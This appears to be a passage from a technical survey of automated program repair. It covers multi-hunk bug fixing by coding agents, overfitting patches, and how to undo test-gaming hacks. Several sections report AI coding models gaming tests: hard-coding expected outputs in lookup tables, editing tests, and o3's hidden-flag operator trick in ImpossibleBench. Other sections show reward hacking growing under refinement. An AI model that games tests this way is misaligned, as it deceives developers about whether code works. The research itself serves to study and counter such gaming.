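Newer coding agents do much better. *Beyond Accuracy* (Nashid, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested four agents on PolyHunk, which adds 32 Python bugs to the 372 Java bugs in Hunk4J. Each agent attempted each of the 404 bugs once, for 1,616 runs in total. The Java runs were in late 2025 and the Python runs in spring 2026.

Unlike the models in the earlier study, the agents had to find the faulty code themselves. They received a description of the bug and could search the project, edit files and run tests.

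| Agent and model | Passed all tests | Edited every file the developers did | Average change in failing tests | Cost of a successful run | Cost of a failed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 92.82% | 66.1% | 2.17 fewer | $1.88 | $3.69 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 87.38% | 75.3% | 2.16 fewer | $0.17 | $0.30 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.07% | 49.3% | 2.10 more | $0.37 | $2.02 |
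| Qwen Code, Qwen3-coder-flash | 26.98% | 40.4% | 1.50 more | $0.49 | $0.62 |

Claude Code passed the tests on all 65 bugs in the Nucleus class and on 13 of the 15 in the Fragment class. Agents can therefore make widely separated edits that pass the tests, which a model working alone seemed unable to do. Codex also did well on scattered bugs, succeeding on 92% of those in the Sprawl class and 73% of those in the Fragment class. The improvement can't be attributed to any one change, because the agents used different models from the earlier study and could also run the tests repeatedly.

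Claude Code and Codex passed the tests more often than they edited all the files in the developers' patch. This is possible because a bug can have more than one fix. For the bug Codec 13, the developers changed three files to handle a missing value safely. Claude Code added a check to one of those files, and both patches pass the tests.

The two weaker agents left more tests failing on average than they started with. Their worst runs added hundreds of failures, up to 543. A tool that checked every edit against the rule about passing tests would have rejected those patches.

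Failed runs were also expensive because the agents kept trying, taking about 12 minutes on average compared with just under five for successful runs. Failed runs accounted for 87.7% of Gemini CLI's total cost. In those runs, it often made several edits without compiling or testing between them. Claude Code's failed runs tended to involve more searching and less editing.

### Incomplete repairs

All four agents failed on 12 of the 404 bugs. For seven of these, at least one agent had edited every file in the developers' patch, so finding the right files wasn't enough. Seven of the 12 needed edits in only one file.

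The bug JacksonDatabind 103 needs a similar change in 26 places across 16 files. Claude Code edited three of the 16 files. Codex edited two of them and two other files that didn't need changing. Nashid and colleagues suggest that an agent list all the places where a change may apply before it starts editing, and check the list again at the end.

A partly correct repair can break working code, as happened with Closure 157. The developers changed three files, but Claude Code and Codex changed only two. Claude Code fixed all 12 failing tests and Codex fixed 10, but their edits made two previously passing tests fail. The edits changed how the program represents certain keys, while the third file still relied on the old form. The new failures were useful evidence of where the missing edit belonged.

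ITER's rule would keep Claude Code's patch as progress because the number of failures fell from 12 to two. AVATAR's rule would reject the patch because it broke passing tests, even though it may have needed only one more edit. Requiring passing tests to keep passing after every edit can therefore block a repair whose edits work only together.

### Helping agents navigate a project

Nashid and colleagues also built Maple, a set of nine search tools that lets an agent look up classes, methods and pieces of code by name. Maple builds an index from the project's syntax trees, so it can distinguish a method's definition from a comment that mentions it. This approach is closer to following the program's structure than to searching for similar lines, as MultiMend does.

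The researchers tested Maple with the two weaker agents on 82 bugs, 50 in Java and 32 in Python. With Maple, Gemini CLI repaired 47 bugs instead of 39 (57.3% versus 47.6%), and Qwen Code repaired 26 instead of 24. These are small differences for agents whose results can vary between identical runs.

The benefit depended on what the agents searched for. To fix the Gson 9 bug, an agent had to add a method to the `JsonWriter` class. Gemini CLI looked up that class and the existing method, then added the new one. Qwen Code looked up a class that didn't need changing and produced an empty patch.

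However, Gemini CLI's patches compiled less often with Maple (92.7%, down from 98.8%) and caused more new test failures on average. Nashid and colleagues suggest that the extra context led to more ambitious edits.

### Choosing the order of the edits

MultiMend works through the hunks in turn without considering how they depend on one another. *Multi²Fixer* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that plans the order. One example is Mockito 17, a bug in a library for creating stand-in objects for tests. A user can ask for an object that implements extra interfaces and can also be saved to a file, but the second request overwrites the first. The repair needs one edit that records the request and another that reads the record when the program creates the object. If the system makes the recording edit first, it can use that edit to work out what the other one has to read.

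Multi²Fixer, published in July 2026, divides this work among several language-model agents. An analysis agent explores the project and writes a report on the cause of the bug. A coordinator then draws a graph of how the hunks are related, with links for four types of relation:

- The hunks need similar fixes.
- One edit has to come before another, such as defining a function before calling it.
- A change in one place requires a matching change elsewhere, such as updating the calls to a function after changing its parameters.
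- A hunk is connected to the bug report or the error message.

The coordinator uses the graph to choose a hunk, and three other agents, called proposers, each write a candidate edit. The coordinator groups similar candidates and gives each candidate c a score:

S(c) = κ(c) + s_ctx(c) + s_state(c) + s_rel(c)

Here κ is the share of proposers that wrote a similar edit. The other terms measure how well the edit fits the bug report and nearby code, the edits already accepted, and the related hunks. Each term ranges from 0 to 1. The coordinator normally accepts the candidate with the highest score, updates the graph and chooses the next hunk. It can also return to an earlier hunk if the edits turn out inconsistent.

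Hu and colleagues don't run the tests after each edit because, they argue, tests can't show whether one hunk is correct while the others are still faulty. The system compiles and tests only complete patches, up to 35 per bug, and uses any errors to revise them. This avoids the problem in the booking program with one failing test, where the search discards every correct edit. An intermediate step could also be judged without a drop in the number of failing tests, which might help with hacked code. But the system's prompts still include failing tests and their error reports, which a successful hack doesn't produce.

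Hu and colleagues compared ways of building patches for the 372 multi-hunk bugs from Defects4J. The table shows the number of correct fixes for three of the five models they used.

| How the system builds the patch | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hunks at once | 52 | 73 | 54 |
| One hunk at a time, in random order | 79 | 113 | 69 |
| One hunk at a time, in the order of the developers' patch | 81 | 116 | 70 |
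| One hunk at a time, in the coordinator's order | 89 | 129 | 72 |

Most of the improvement came from working on one hunk at a time. Across the five models, following the coordinator's order instead of the order in the developers' patch added 2 to 13 fixes. Some of the difference between the first two rows may come from the proposers, since only the versions that repair one hunk at a time are described as having three.

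Hu and colleagues also compared the complete Multi²Fixer system with eleven others, including ITER, MultiMend and the earlier prompts from Nashid and colleagues. With GPT-3.5, Multi²Fixer correctly fixed 326 of the 835 bugs in Defects4J. The closest competitor tested on all 835 was PReMM, which fixed 307. PReMM groups related faulty methods and repairs the groups in a fixed way. MultiMend fixed 149, but it uses its own model, which is far smaller than GPT-3.5. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Multi²Fixer fixed 420.

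A fairer comparison used GPT-3.5 for every system on 185 security vulnerabilities that needed several edits. Multi²Fixer repaired 30, PReMM 19, ChatRepair 15 and MultiMend 13. Models may have seen the fixes for older bugs during training, so Hu and colleagues also looked separately at vulnerabilities fixed in 2022 or later. Multi²Fixer and PReMM each repaired 10 of those.

The coordinator often gets stuck on bugs with many hunks. On 11 of 16 bugs with ten or more hunks, it kept revising earlier edits until it reached its limit of 20 steps. In a sample of 20 failed repairs, seven involved hunks whose correct edits depended on several other hunks at once.

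In the main experiments, the system was also told which functions were faulty. Without that information, it repaired three of the 44 multi-hunk vulnerabilities in a Java collection instead of five, and its results on single-hunk vulnerabilities did not change.

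## How often is a patch that passes the tests still wrong?

Repair rates often count every patch that passes the tests, right or wrong. The share of wrong patches was about 8% for MultiMend on a set of well-tested contest programs, but more than 90% for three prominent repair tools of the early 2010s. Those early tools had no language model and couldn't read the tests, yet most of their passing patches were a form of specification gaming.

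### Fixing a bug by deleting the feature

Qi and colleagues re-examined the published patches of GenProg and two related tools, RSRepair and AE. They applied each patch, reran the tests and compared the program's output with the correct output. They then studied every patch that passed. For each one they judged wrong, they wrote a new test that exposed the fault and checked that the developers' version handled the new input correctly.

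| Tool | Patches examined | Passed the tests | Correct | Passed, but equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

An earlier paper had credited GenProg with repairing 55 of 105 bugs. The five correct patches covered only two of them.

The last column counts patches that amounted to removing one statement or block, or to adding a single `return` or `exit`. These patches often passed because only one test exposed the bug and no other test used the feature that contained it, so removing the feature made the failure go away. In libtiff, an image library, the patches deleted a faulty check for oversized numbers, which reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code.

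To show how weak the tests were, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for three, at least as many as any of the other tools. Deleting code is occasionally the right fix, and for two of Kali's three correct patches, the developers had also only deleted an `if` statement. The incorrect patches often changed the same line or function as the developers' patches, so they could help someone find the fault.

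### Checks that accepted wrong output

When Qi and colleagues ran the tests properly, nearly three quarters of GenProg's patches failed. For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked that the program finished without reporting an error but didn't check the image it produced. GenProg accepted 155 libtiff patches using these tests, and 137 of them gave wrong output.

GenProg tested its patches to PHP, a programming language, with a script that was itself written in PHP and ran on the patched version. A bad patch could therefore crash the script, or make it report success after a test had failed, and GenProg counted both as a pass. Only 29 of the 196 accepted patches actually passed the tests. The effect is similar to that of a Lua interpreter whose `assert` never fails, but GenProg produced it through random edits, without a model that understood how the scoring worked.

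Qi and colleagues then repaired the scripts, added their new tests and ran GenProg again on the bugs it had patched wrongly. It produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all wrong. After two more tests ruled those out, GenProg produced no more patches.

Better tests stopped the false repairs but did not lead to real ones. One likely reason is that GenProg could rarely write the correct patch, since it only deletes code or copies it from elsewhere in the program. Another is that most of the bugs had a single failing test, so the search could not detect partial progress. Today's language models can write a far wider range of patches, so the first reason applies much less to them.

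### Student programs with two test suites

In the same year, *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues) measured overfitting with held-out tests, much as SpecBench does now. The researchers collected 998 buggy versions of six small C programs from an introductory programming course. Each program had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements. The other covered every branch of the instructor's solution, and a tool called KLEE generated most of its tests from that solution. The researchers gave a repair tool one suite to find a patch and used the other to assess the patch.

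Guided by the instructor's tests, GenProg and RSRepair each found a passing patch for nearly 60% of the programs. The median patch from each tool passed only 75% of the held-out tests. If a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were about as likely to break held-out behaviour as to fix it. A hacked program already passes every visible test, so an edit can damage a lot of behaviour that apparently works.

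One of the assignments was to return the median of three numbers. A student's version returned nothing when the third number was the median and the first was the largest, as in 8, 2, 6. Guided by the generated tests, GenProg produced this patch, put here into Python:

```python
def median(a, b, c):
    if a == b or a == c or c < a < b:     return a
    if b < a:                             return c   # new check
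    if b == c or a < b < c or c < b < a:  return b
    if a < c < b:                         return c
```

The new check returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. This is right for 8, 2, 6 but wrong for 6, 2, 8, where the function now returns 8. Only one of the six generated tests has a second number smaller than the first, and its third number happens to be the median. The patched program passes all six generated tests but only five of the instructor's seven, one fewer than before the repair. With a different random starting point, GenProg found a much better patch for the same bug.

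Across all the programs, patches guided by the generated tests did far worse on the instructor's tests than patches guided by the instructor's tests did on the generated ones. Running every branch evidently wasn't enough, because the inputs also had to distinguish correct patches from ones that passed by luck. Smaller test suites also made overfitting worse.

Two proposed remedies did little. Removing unnecessary edits from GenProg's patches had no measurable effect. Combining several patches for the same bug and returning the majority output helped in only one case, where the individual patches were poor, and the gain was negligible.

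The students overfitted as well. They could submit as often as they liked, and a grading program showed them only how many tests they had passed. Their final versions did not do statistically significantly better than the tools' patches on the held-out tests. So a programmer can overfit to tests without seeing them, by revising until the score is perfect. These were tiny programs by beginners, though, so the exact rates are weak evidence about large projects.

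### Patches for several places

MultiMend's results suggest that passing patches are wrong more often when a bug needs edits in several places. Gharibi and colleagues compared the first passing patch for each bug with the developers' fix. They counted the patch as correct if it was identical to the fix or had the same effect, or if it matched a patch from another tool that other researchers had already reviewed. One of them checked the patches and consulted a second when in doubt. The table shows how many passing patches were correct.

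| Benchmark | Single-hunk bugs | Multi-hunk bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Defects4J (Java) | 121 of 184 (66%) | 28 of 75 (37%) |
| Codeflaws (C) | 1,786 of 2,346 (76%) | 78 of 114 (68%) |
| BugsInPy (Python) | 46 of 145 (32%) | 3 of 80 (4%) |
| RunBugRun (JavaScript) | 88 of 93 (95%) | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| All benchmarks | 2,106 of 2,836 (74%) | 121 of 285 (42%) |

The last row also includes two small benchmarks that have no multi-hunk bugs.

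The drop from 74% correct for single-hunk patches to 42% for multi-hunk patches exaggerates the effect of multiple hunks, because a large share of the multi-hunk patches come from BugsInPy, where the tests are weak for every kind of bug. If multi-hunk patches had been correct as often as single-hunk patches from the same benchmark, about 177 of the 285 (62%) would have been correct. The actual rate is still 20 points lower, which fits Gharibi and colleagues' observation that fixing one hunk is sometimes enough to pass every test.

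A longer search may also make it more likely that a wrong patch passes the tests. On the newer part of Defects4J, MultiMend tried a median of 9.5 candidates before it reached a correct patch, but 23.5 before it reached a passing patch of any kind. Gharibi and colleagues suggest that natural-looking fixes tend to rank near the top, while lower-ranked candidates are more likely to be contrived edits that pass because of a gap in the tests. A bug with several hunks usually requires trying more candidates, which gives a wrong patch more chances to pass.

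The study of coding agents by Nashid and colleagues gives less direct evidence of the same problem. Claude Code passed all the tests on 375 of the 404 multi-hunk bugs, but it edited every file in the developers' patch on only 267. So on at least 108 bugs, more than a quarter of the total, it passed the tests without editing every file the developers had changed. The same subtraction gives at least 49 such bugs for Codex.

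Those patches may still be correct, since a bug can have more than one fix and the developers may have included cleanup that the fix didn't require. But an agent that edited every file could still have missed a hunk in one of them. The study measured success by the tests alone, so nobody knows how many of the 375 patches are correct.

### Wrong verdicts on SWE-bench

SWE-bench Verified has been one of the main benchmarks for coding models. It contains 500 real issues from Python projects, which professional developers screened for fair tests. Martinez and Franch (2026) note in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* that, unlike Defects4J, which supplies tests that expose each bug, SWE-bench gives the repair system only the issue description and the code, and hides the tests used to evaluate the patch.

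Even so, patches can pass those hidden tests and be wrong. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined the accepted patches of three systems. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran all of each project's existing test files, 7.8% of the accepted patches failed, which lowered the systems' scores by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

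To find further errors, they built PatchDiff, a tool for *differential testing*. This means running two versions of a program on the same inputs and looking for differences. PatchDiff compares a generated patch with the developers' fix:

1. It runs the existing tests and records which functions lead to the code that either patch changed. It chooses up to ten functions that the tests call directly, starting with those closest to the change.
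2. For each function, it gives a language model both patches and the relevant code, and asks for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
3. If a new test fails with both patches, the model gets up to two chances to correct it so that it passes with the developers' fix.
4. It discards tests that stray from the chosen function.

PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 29.6% of the accepted patches. A difference isn't always a mistake, because an issue description may leave room for several reasonable behaviours. The researchers therefore inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them definitely wrong. From this sample, they estimate that about 11% of all accepted patches were incorrect and that the systems' scores were about six points too high.

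One of the wrong patches closely resembles the deletions of ten years earlier. In SymPy, an algebra library, creating a point with automatic evaluation switched off produced an error about imaginary coordinates, even if the coordinates were real. The developers corrected the check for imaginary coordinates, but the generated patch skipped it whenever evaluation was off. This removed the error but also let the program accept a point with an imaginary coordinate. PatchDiff exposed the fault by trying to create such a point.

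These patches came from systems of 2024 and early 2025. The later audits by Yao and colleagues covered much newer models and refuted 7.6% of passing submissions on the same benchmark. The two figures come from different methods, so comparing them doesn't show whether the problem has shrunk.

### Tests written by the model

When a bug report comes without a test, some repair systems write their own. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such tests can be trusted. For each of 449 issues, one system wrote a patch and another wrote a test from the issue description. The researchers then checked the patches against the developers' hidden tests. Both models they used, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are now old.

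With Claude, 50 of the 229 patches that passed the generated test (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o, the rate was 33.0%. The researchers didn't try to determine whether the patch or the generated test was at fault in each case.

They then tried to improve the patches that had failed the generated test. In a loop of up to 15 rounds, the model looked at the failure and revised the code, the test or both. With Claude, 22 more patches passed, but 14 of them failed the hidden tests. One of the remaining eight had been correct from the start, and the loop broke two other patches that had been correct, so the net gain was five correct patches.

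In one issue, the web framework Django displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation, with single quotes. The generated test checked one simple value. The revised patch converted the value to JSON and, if the conversion failed, displayed the placeholder for an empty field. The hidden tests included a value that JSON can't represent and required Django to show it in Python's notation. With the patch, a field containing such a value would have looked empty.

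Ahmed and colleagues also tried hiding the generated test and telling the model only whether its patch had passed. For Claude, 13 of the 18 newly passing patches were wrong. When they also removed hints such as the suspected faulty line, 8 of 14 were wrong. GPT-4o's results were similar. The samples are too small to rank these settings, but in all of them more than half of the newly passing patches were wrong. Hiding the test also slightly reduced the number of correct patches.

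When the models were shown the developers' real tests, 5.8% of Claude's passing patches and 11.3% of GPT-4o's counted as overfitted. These rates are much lower than the earlier ones but aren't comparable with them, because the only remaining check was whether a patch had broken older features. That check could miss a patch that fitted the visible tests too narrowly.

### Judging a patch without the developers' fix

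To measure almost all of these error rates, researchers relied on the developers' fix, a model solution or tests written by someone who knew what the program should do. A developer who suspects that an agent has gamed the tests of a new project often has none of these. The last column of the table is an inference from how each method works.

| Method | What it needs | Use on a gamed submission with no reference solution |
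|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the developers' fix | The fix | None |
| The project's remaining tests | Tests that the grader didn't run | Useful in an older project, if the agent hasn't changed them |
| New tests | A source of correct outputs | Possible from a specification, but less reliable |
| Differential testing | A second version of the program | Shows a difference, but not which version is right |

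New tests are the most promising option, but they need expected outputs. Smith and colleagues suggest that the unpatched program could supply them in some situations. This is reasonable for features that already work. In a hacked program, however, the expected outputs would include those produced by the hack, so any patch that removed the hack would fail the tests.

A language model can instead work out the expected outputs from a description. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, between a fifth and a third of the patches that passed tests written this way were wrong by the developers' standard, which gives a rough idea of the risk. Newer models probably write better tests, but a vague description will remain a problem for any model.

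Good extra tests may expose a wrong patch without helping the tool find a correct one. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) describes an experiment that added automatically generated tests to the repair of 224 Defects4J bugs. The tests often changed the tool's patch but weren't effective at turning incorrect patches into correct ones. GenProg's second run had a similar outcome.

Differential testing without a reference could compare several independent attempts at the same task. If two attempts give different answers to the same input, at least one is probably wrong, unless the specification allows both. Agreement is weaker evidence that the attempts are right, because patches that satisfy the same weak tests can share the same mistakes, as Smith and colleagues' failed voting experiment showed. Several models could also all hard-code the same visible answers.

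Ahmed and colleagues found one possible warning sign that needs no reference. They measured how much of each change the generated test ran. The median was 100% for correct patches and less than 80% for overfitted ones. Yao and colleagues' auditor checks for the same sign when it searches for ghost branches, but a lookup table wouldn't show it.

### Overfitting without reading the tests

GenProg and a coding model can both produce a patch that passes the tests but does the wrong thing, though for different reasons. GenProg makes random changes and scores them only by how many tests pass. It can't read the tests or create a new constant or condition. Its patches overfit because it tries many candidates and keeps whichever passes, and deletions are plentiful and easy to find.

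A model that can read the tests can pass them without fixing the bug, either by copying the expected outputs into the program or by changing the test. In Ahmed and colleagues' loop, which allowed changes to the test, Claude changed only the code in 18 of its 22 new passes, only the test in three and both in one. Some of the test changes may have been legitimate corrections.

Hiding the tests from a model therefore blocks the most direct kind of gaming but does not prevent overfitting by selection. The students and GenProg overfitted when they had only a score, and so did Claude when it saw only pass or fail. Direct gaming and overfitting by selection can also occur together, as when SpecBench's search program selected the lookup table.

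The difference probably affects how a developer can fix the code. The developer can restore a safety check that a search deleted, but may have to write a missing feature from scratch to replace a table of answers.

It also affects which repair tool to trust to fix a hack. MultiMend's model doesn't see the test results, so it has little opportunity to tailor a patch to a particular test, though its search can still select a bad patch by accident. A coding agent normally reads the tests as it works, so it can write a new special case and keep it because it passes.

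## Can a hack spread over several places be undone one edit at a time?

MultiMend keeps an edit if it makes some failing tests pass, and it rejects a finished patch that breaks a test that passed before. Both rules cause trouble when the code contains a hack, since many tests pass only because of the code that must be removed. The invented online shop, with its lookup table and loosened test helper, is an example.

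### Repairing the online shop

In the shop, C and T look up the stored shipping cost of a known parcel, and F charges £5.00 for any other parcel. The tax function G drops the pence, and the loosened helper H accepts the result. All ten visible tests pass, but three of the four held-out tests fail.

Suppose somebody has found all these places and gives a repair tool the 14 tests, along with permission to edit the helper. The tool's model has written the right edit for each place. Two of the eight parcels in the table also happen to cost £5.00. A search that tries one edit at a time then goes like this:

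| Edit tried | Visible tests that fail | Held-out tests that fail | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | |
| Delete the lookup (C and T) | 6 | 3 | Reject |
| Restore the helper (H) | 2 | 3 | Reject |
| Correct the fallback (F) | 0 | 0 | Accept and stop |

Deleting the lookup sends all eight parcels to F, which is wrong for six of them. Restoring the helper exposes the tax error. Both edits are right, but neither makes a failing test pass, so the search reverts both. ITER's looser rule would reject them too, because each raises the number of failures. The search stops after correcting F, with the table, the loosened helper and the tax error still in place.

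The lookup and the fallback are on neighbouring lines, so a tool might treat them as one hunk and replace both. That patch would also pass the tests, but the tax error and the helper would remain.

The whole hack comes out if the tool is willing to make the test results worse for a while:

| Step | Failing tests |
|---|---|
| Start | 3 |
| Restore the helper (H) | 5 |
| Delete the lookup (C and T) | 11 |
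| Correct the fallback (F) | 2 |
| Correct the tax function (G) | 0 |

The extra failures are useful. Restoring the original helper makes two tests check the tax to the penny. After the lookup is removed, 12 tests, up from four, check the shipping calculation, so a narrow fix is less likely to pass. Once F is right, the two tests that still fail both run G and no passing test does, so G has an Ochiai score of 1.

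Another order never breaks a passing test: correct F, delete the lookup, correct G, then restore H. The first edit reduces the number of failures from 3 to 0. The other three don't change any test result, so the tests give a repair tool no basis for making them. Somebody would also have to know that G is wrong before restoring H could reveal it.

In either order, the tool must accept an edit that doesn't reduce the number of failures. If it relies on the tests to expose the tax error, it must also let passing tests fail temporarily. The 14 tests can't show whether the hack is gone, because they also all pass after the poor one-edit repair.

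### What could replace the two rules

Before the repair begins, a developer can protect the tests by restoring them from a version that predates the agent's work and stopping the repair tool from editing them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a related precaution used in training a coding model. The developers scored each patch in a separate environment, so changes the model made to its own environment couldn't reach the verifier.

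In the shop, the search would then start with five failures. It would accept the corrections to F and G, since each makes some tests pass. Only the lookup table would remain, and it would return correct prices until the shop changes its rates.

Removing the table requires a rule about the code itself, such as a ban on branches that single out test inputs. Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, tried a similar check on 34 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In each task, the developers' fix had removed a substantial piece of code, and the new check failed any patch that kept it. Four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, passed the original tests in 86 of 136 attempts, but 29 of those 86 patches kept the code.

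The same researchers examined 1,703 passing patches from five older systems. In 29% of them, the model had kept the logic that the developers removed and added a condition or bypass around it. A model that repaired the shop's code this way might add a condition for the three failing parcels and leave the rest unchanged. Keeping old code isn't always a mistake, but a repair tool that tends to keep it may leave the hack in place.

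A ban on special cases would need exceptions for legitimate ones, and it would miss disguised ones. The lookup-table compiler that Zhao and colleagues found in SpecBench stored a hash of each test program, a short code computed from its text, so searching the compiler's source for the test programs would find nothing.

The tax function has no special case to ban. If the original helper had been just as loose, restoring it wouldn't have exposed the error either. Someone would have to compare the code with the specification, or write a stricter test from it. The Beam developers used a language-model judge for part of this work. It read the code and the verifier whenever a submission passed, and submissions it classified as successful hacks earned no reward.

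New tests need checking as well. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026), language models wrote tests to block wrong patches that the existing tests had accepted. Of these new tests, 61.9% failed on the correct patch, so the researchers counted a test only if it passed on the correct patch and failed on the exploit. The shop's developers have the exploit but no correct version, so a person would have to check the tests' expected values.

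### Editing or rewriting

The routines in SpecBench's SQL database each work alone but share no record of columns and names. There is no table to delete, so a repair has to add that record, make the JOIN routine fill it in, and make the GROUP BY routine read from it. The first two edits wouldn't change any test result. A query combining JOIN and GROUP BY could pass only after the third, so a search that requires every edit to improve the test results would discard the first two.

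Ordinary refinement may have the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it can raise the visible score by fixing individual features without improving the structure those features share.

Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, compared local edits with starting again on 488 failing programs written by three models. Tests that a user could see were enough to locate a fault in only 44 of them. The largest group, 212 programs, passed every visible test and failed only hidden ones, just as a successful hack does. To get a larger sample, Jha used a stronger test suite that a user wouldn't have, which raised the number of programs with a located fault to 177.

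For each of these programs, the model had 16 attempts at each of three tasks:

| Task | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Write a new solution without seeing the failed one | 10.1% |
| Replace the most suspicious lines | 4.3% |
| Replace an equally long stretch of unrelated code | 1.1% |

New solutions succeeded on 40 programs where local edits never did, while only local edits succeeded on three others. In almost half the local attempts, the model wrote back exactly the code that Jha had removed, apparently because the surrounding code led it to the same answer. That could be a serious problem with gamed code, where a model filling a gap next to a lookup table may write another lookup.

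Starting again had a clear advantage over local edits for two of the three models and for a fourth that Jha tested separately, but not for Gemma 4. Local edits were far shorter, at about 22 tokens against 371 for a new solution, but a single new solution succeeded more often than 16 local attempts combined.

Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, found a similar pattern in contest programs. They either gave OpenAI models a person's buggy submission and asked for a fix that changed as few lines as possible, or gave them only the problem and asked for a new solution. The table shows the results for GPT-5.1, grouped by how much of the code the person's own fix left unchanged.

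| Similarity of the person's fix to the buggy code | Small fix by GPT-5.1 | New solution by GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60–70% | 83% | 97% |
| 70–80% | 91% | 97% |
| 80–90% | 86% | 98% |
| 90–100% | 95% | 93% |

Small fixes did slightly better only where the person had changed very little. A more elaborate prompt that pushed the model harder towards small edits lowered its success rate or left it unchanged in every group. The comparison could favour new solutions, since the models may have seen solutions to these problems in training.

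Other experiments favour editing. In *Solvita* (2026), which presents a system for programming contests, patching the previous draft beat regenerating the whole program for every model and benchmark reported. With GPT-5.4, patching raised the success rate from 75.8% to 82.4% on one benchmark and from 41.3% to 49.3% on another. Regenerated programs often broke something the previous draft had got right. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) likewise found that repairing a draft used fewer tokens and helped stronger models more, with most of the gain in the first two rounds. But it suggests that independent new solutions may be a better use of tokens when most failures are wrong answers rather than crashes.

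The results may differ because the models were allowed to change different things. Jha's models had to fill a fixed gap, often one line long, while Solvita revises its own draft with search-and-replace edits. But widening Jha's gap to five lines didn't eliminate the difference.

These are all short programs, but the reference solution for the SQL database has about 30,000 lines. Rewriting a program of that size would take a lot of work and could break features that work. An agent aiming at the same visible tests might also build the same isolated routines again. A reasonable compromise is probably to design the shared structure first, rewrite the routines that depend on it, and judge the result only once all of them are finished. Nobody seems to have compared these options on a hacked program that large.

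### When refinement widens the gap

Repairing code through a series of small edits is a form of repeated refinement, which can make reward hacking worse. In Zhao and colleagues' earlier study of GPU kernels, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026), three models worked on 43 kernels and on programs for ten optimisation problems, such as scheduling and packing. At each step, the agent proposed edits, measured a visible score and chose which version to develop next. The gap between visible and real success more than doubled between step 10 and step 100.

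The researchers counted a run as reward hacking if the visible score improved but the real one didn't. For the optimisation problems, the real score was the result on a complete set of test cases instead of a small sample. 73.8% of kernel runs and 46.8% of the others counted as hacks. Some of these may have been honest improvements that didn't raise the real score, such as a faster kernel that didn't speed up a full training job.

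According to the researchers, the gap widens because early steps capture most of the genuine gains, and later ones increasingly select versions that exploit the score. Once an agent finds an exploit, it tends to build on it. A repair tool that keeps refining a hacked program could do the same if the visible tests remain its only guide.

They also tried a remedy called retrospection, in which the model reviews the history of its edits for signs of reward hacking. Later prompts included any warning from this review, but the score stayed the same. The table gives the share of runs that counted as hacks.

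| When the model reviewed its work | Kernels | Optimisation problems |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After a random 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After a random 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After a random 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

Reviewing 15% of steps helped with kernels but reviewing 10% or 20% didn't, which is hard to explain, so part of the effect may be chance. Reviews after each new best score also helped with kernels, but they coincided with much more hacking on the optimisation problems. Self-criticism is therefore a weak substitute for a better acceptance rule.

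Refinement doesn't always have this effect. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents repeatedly rewrote the software that controls how they work, and the researchers selected versions by a numerical grade. Reward hacking on separate kernel tasks fell over successive selected versions, although the grade didn't measure it. The researchers had deliberately kept the score that guided each agent's work separate from the one used to select agents. They couldn't identify which rewrites reduced the hacking.

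### Tests that no honest patch can pass

In the shop example, a complete repair eventually passes every test, but it can't if a test contradicts the specification. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created such tasks for *ImpossibleBench* by having Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests in existing benchmarks. In the "one-off" version, a single expected value is wrong, such as a test that expects a function to return 3 when the right answer is 2. In the "conflicting" version, the original check remains and another contradicts it.

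The benchmark has 349 repository tasks from SWE-bench and 103 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, each in both versions. For the repository tasks, the researchers removed altered tests that passed with the original fix or with no fix. They told the models to put the specification first, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a flawed test, so any pass counts as cheating.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off repository tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 50% of the conflicting tasks and o3 passed 49%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off contest problems. These models are from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones, but the programs they wrote are good examples of what a repair tool might have to undo.

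One of o3's hacks has two parts that depend on each other. A test for the web framework Django required two fields to be unequal at first and equal after a sorting comparison. o3 changed the less-than operator to set a hidden flag and the equality operator to give a different answer once the flag was set. If a repair tool removes either part, the test fails, so the usual rules would restore that part. Removing both parts also makes the test fail, but this is the right result, so a correct repair of this program ends with more failing tests than it started with.

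Other models changed the tests, recognised a particular test's input, counted calls so that the same input could give two results, or returned an object that compared as equal to any string. Making the test files read-only blocked the first trick but not the others. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, solvable tasks.

Averaged over the models, allowing repeated submissions with feedback raised the cheating rate on conflicting repository tasks from 33% to 38%, and the pass rate on possible tasks from 80% to 83%. A model in a repair loop is in a similar position when it keeps getting back the same failure and has no legitimate way to fix it.

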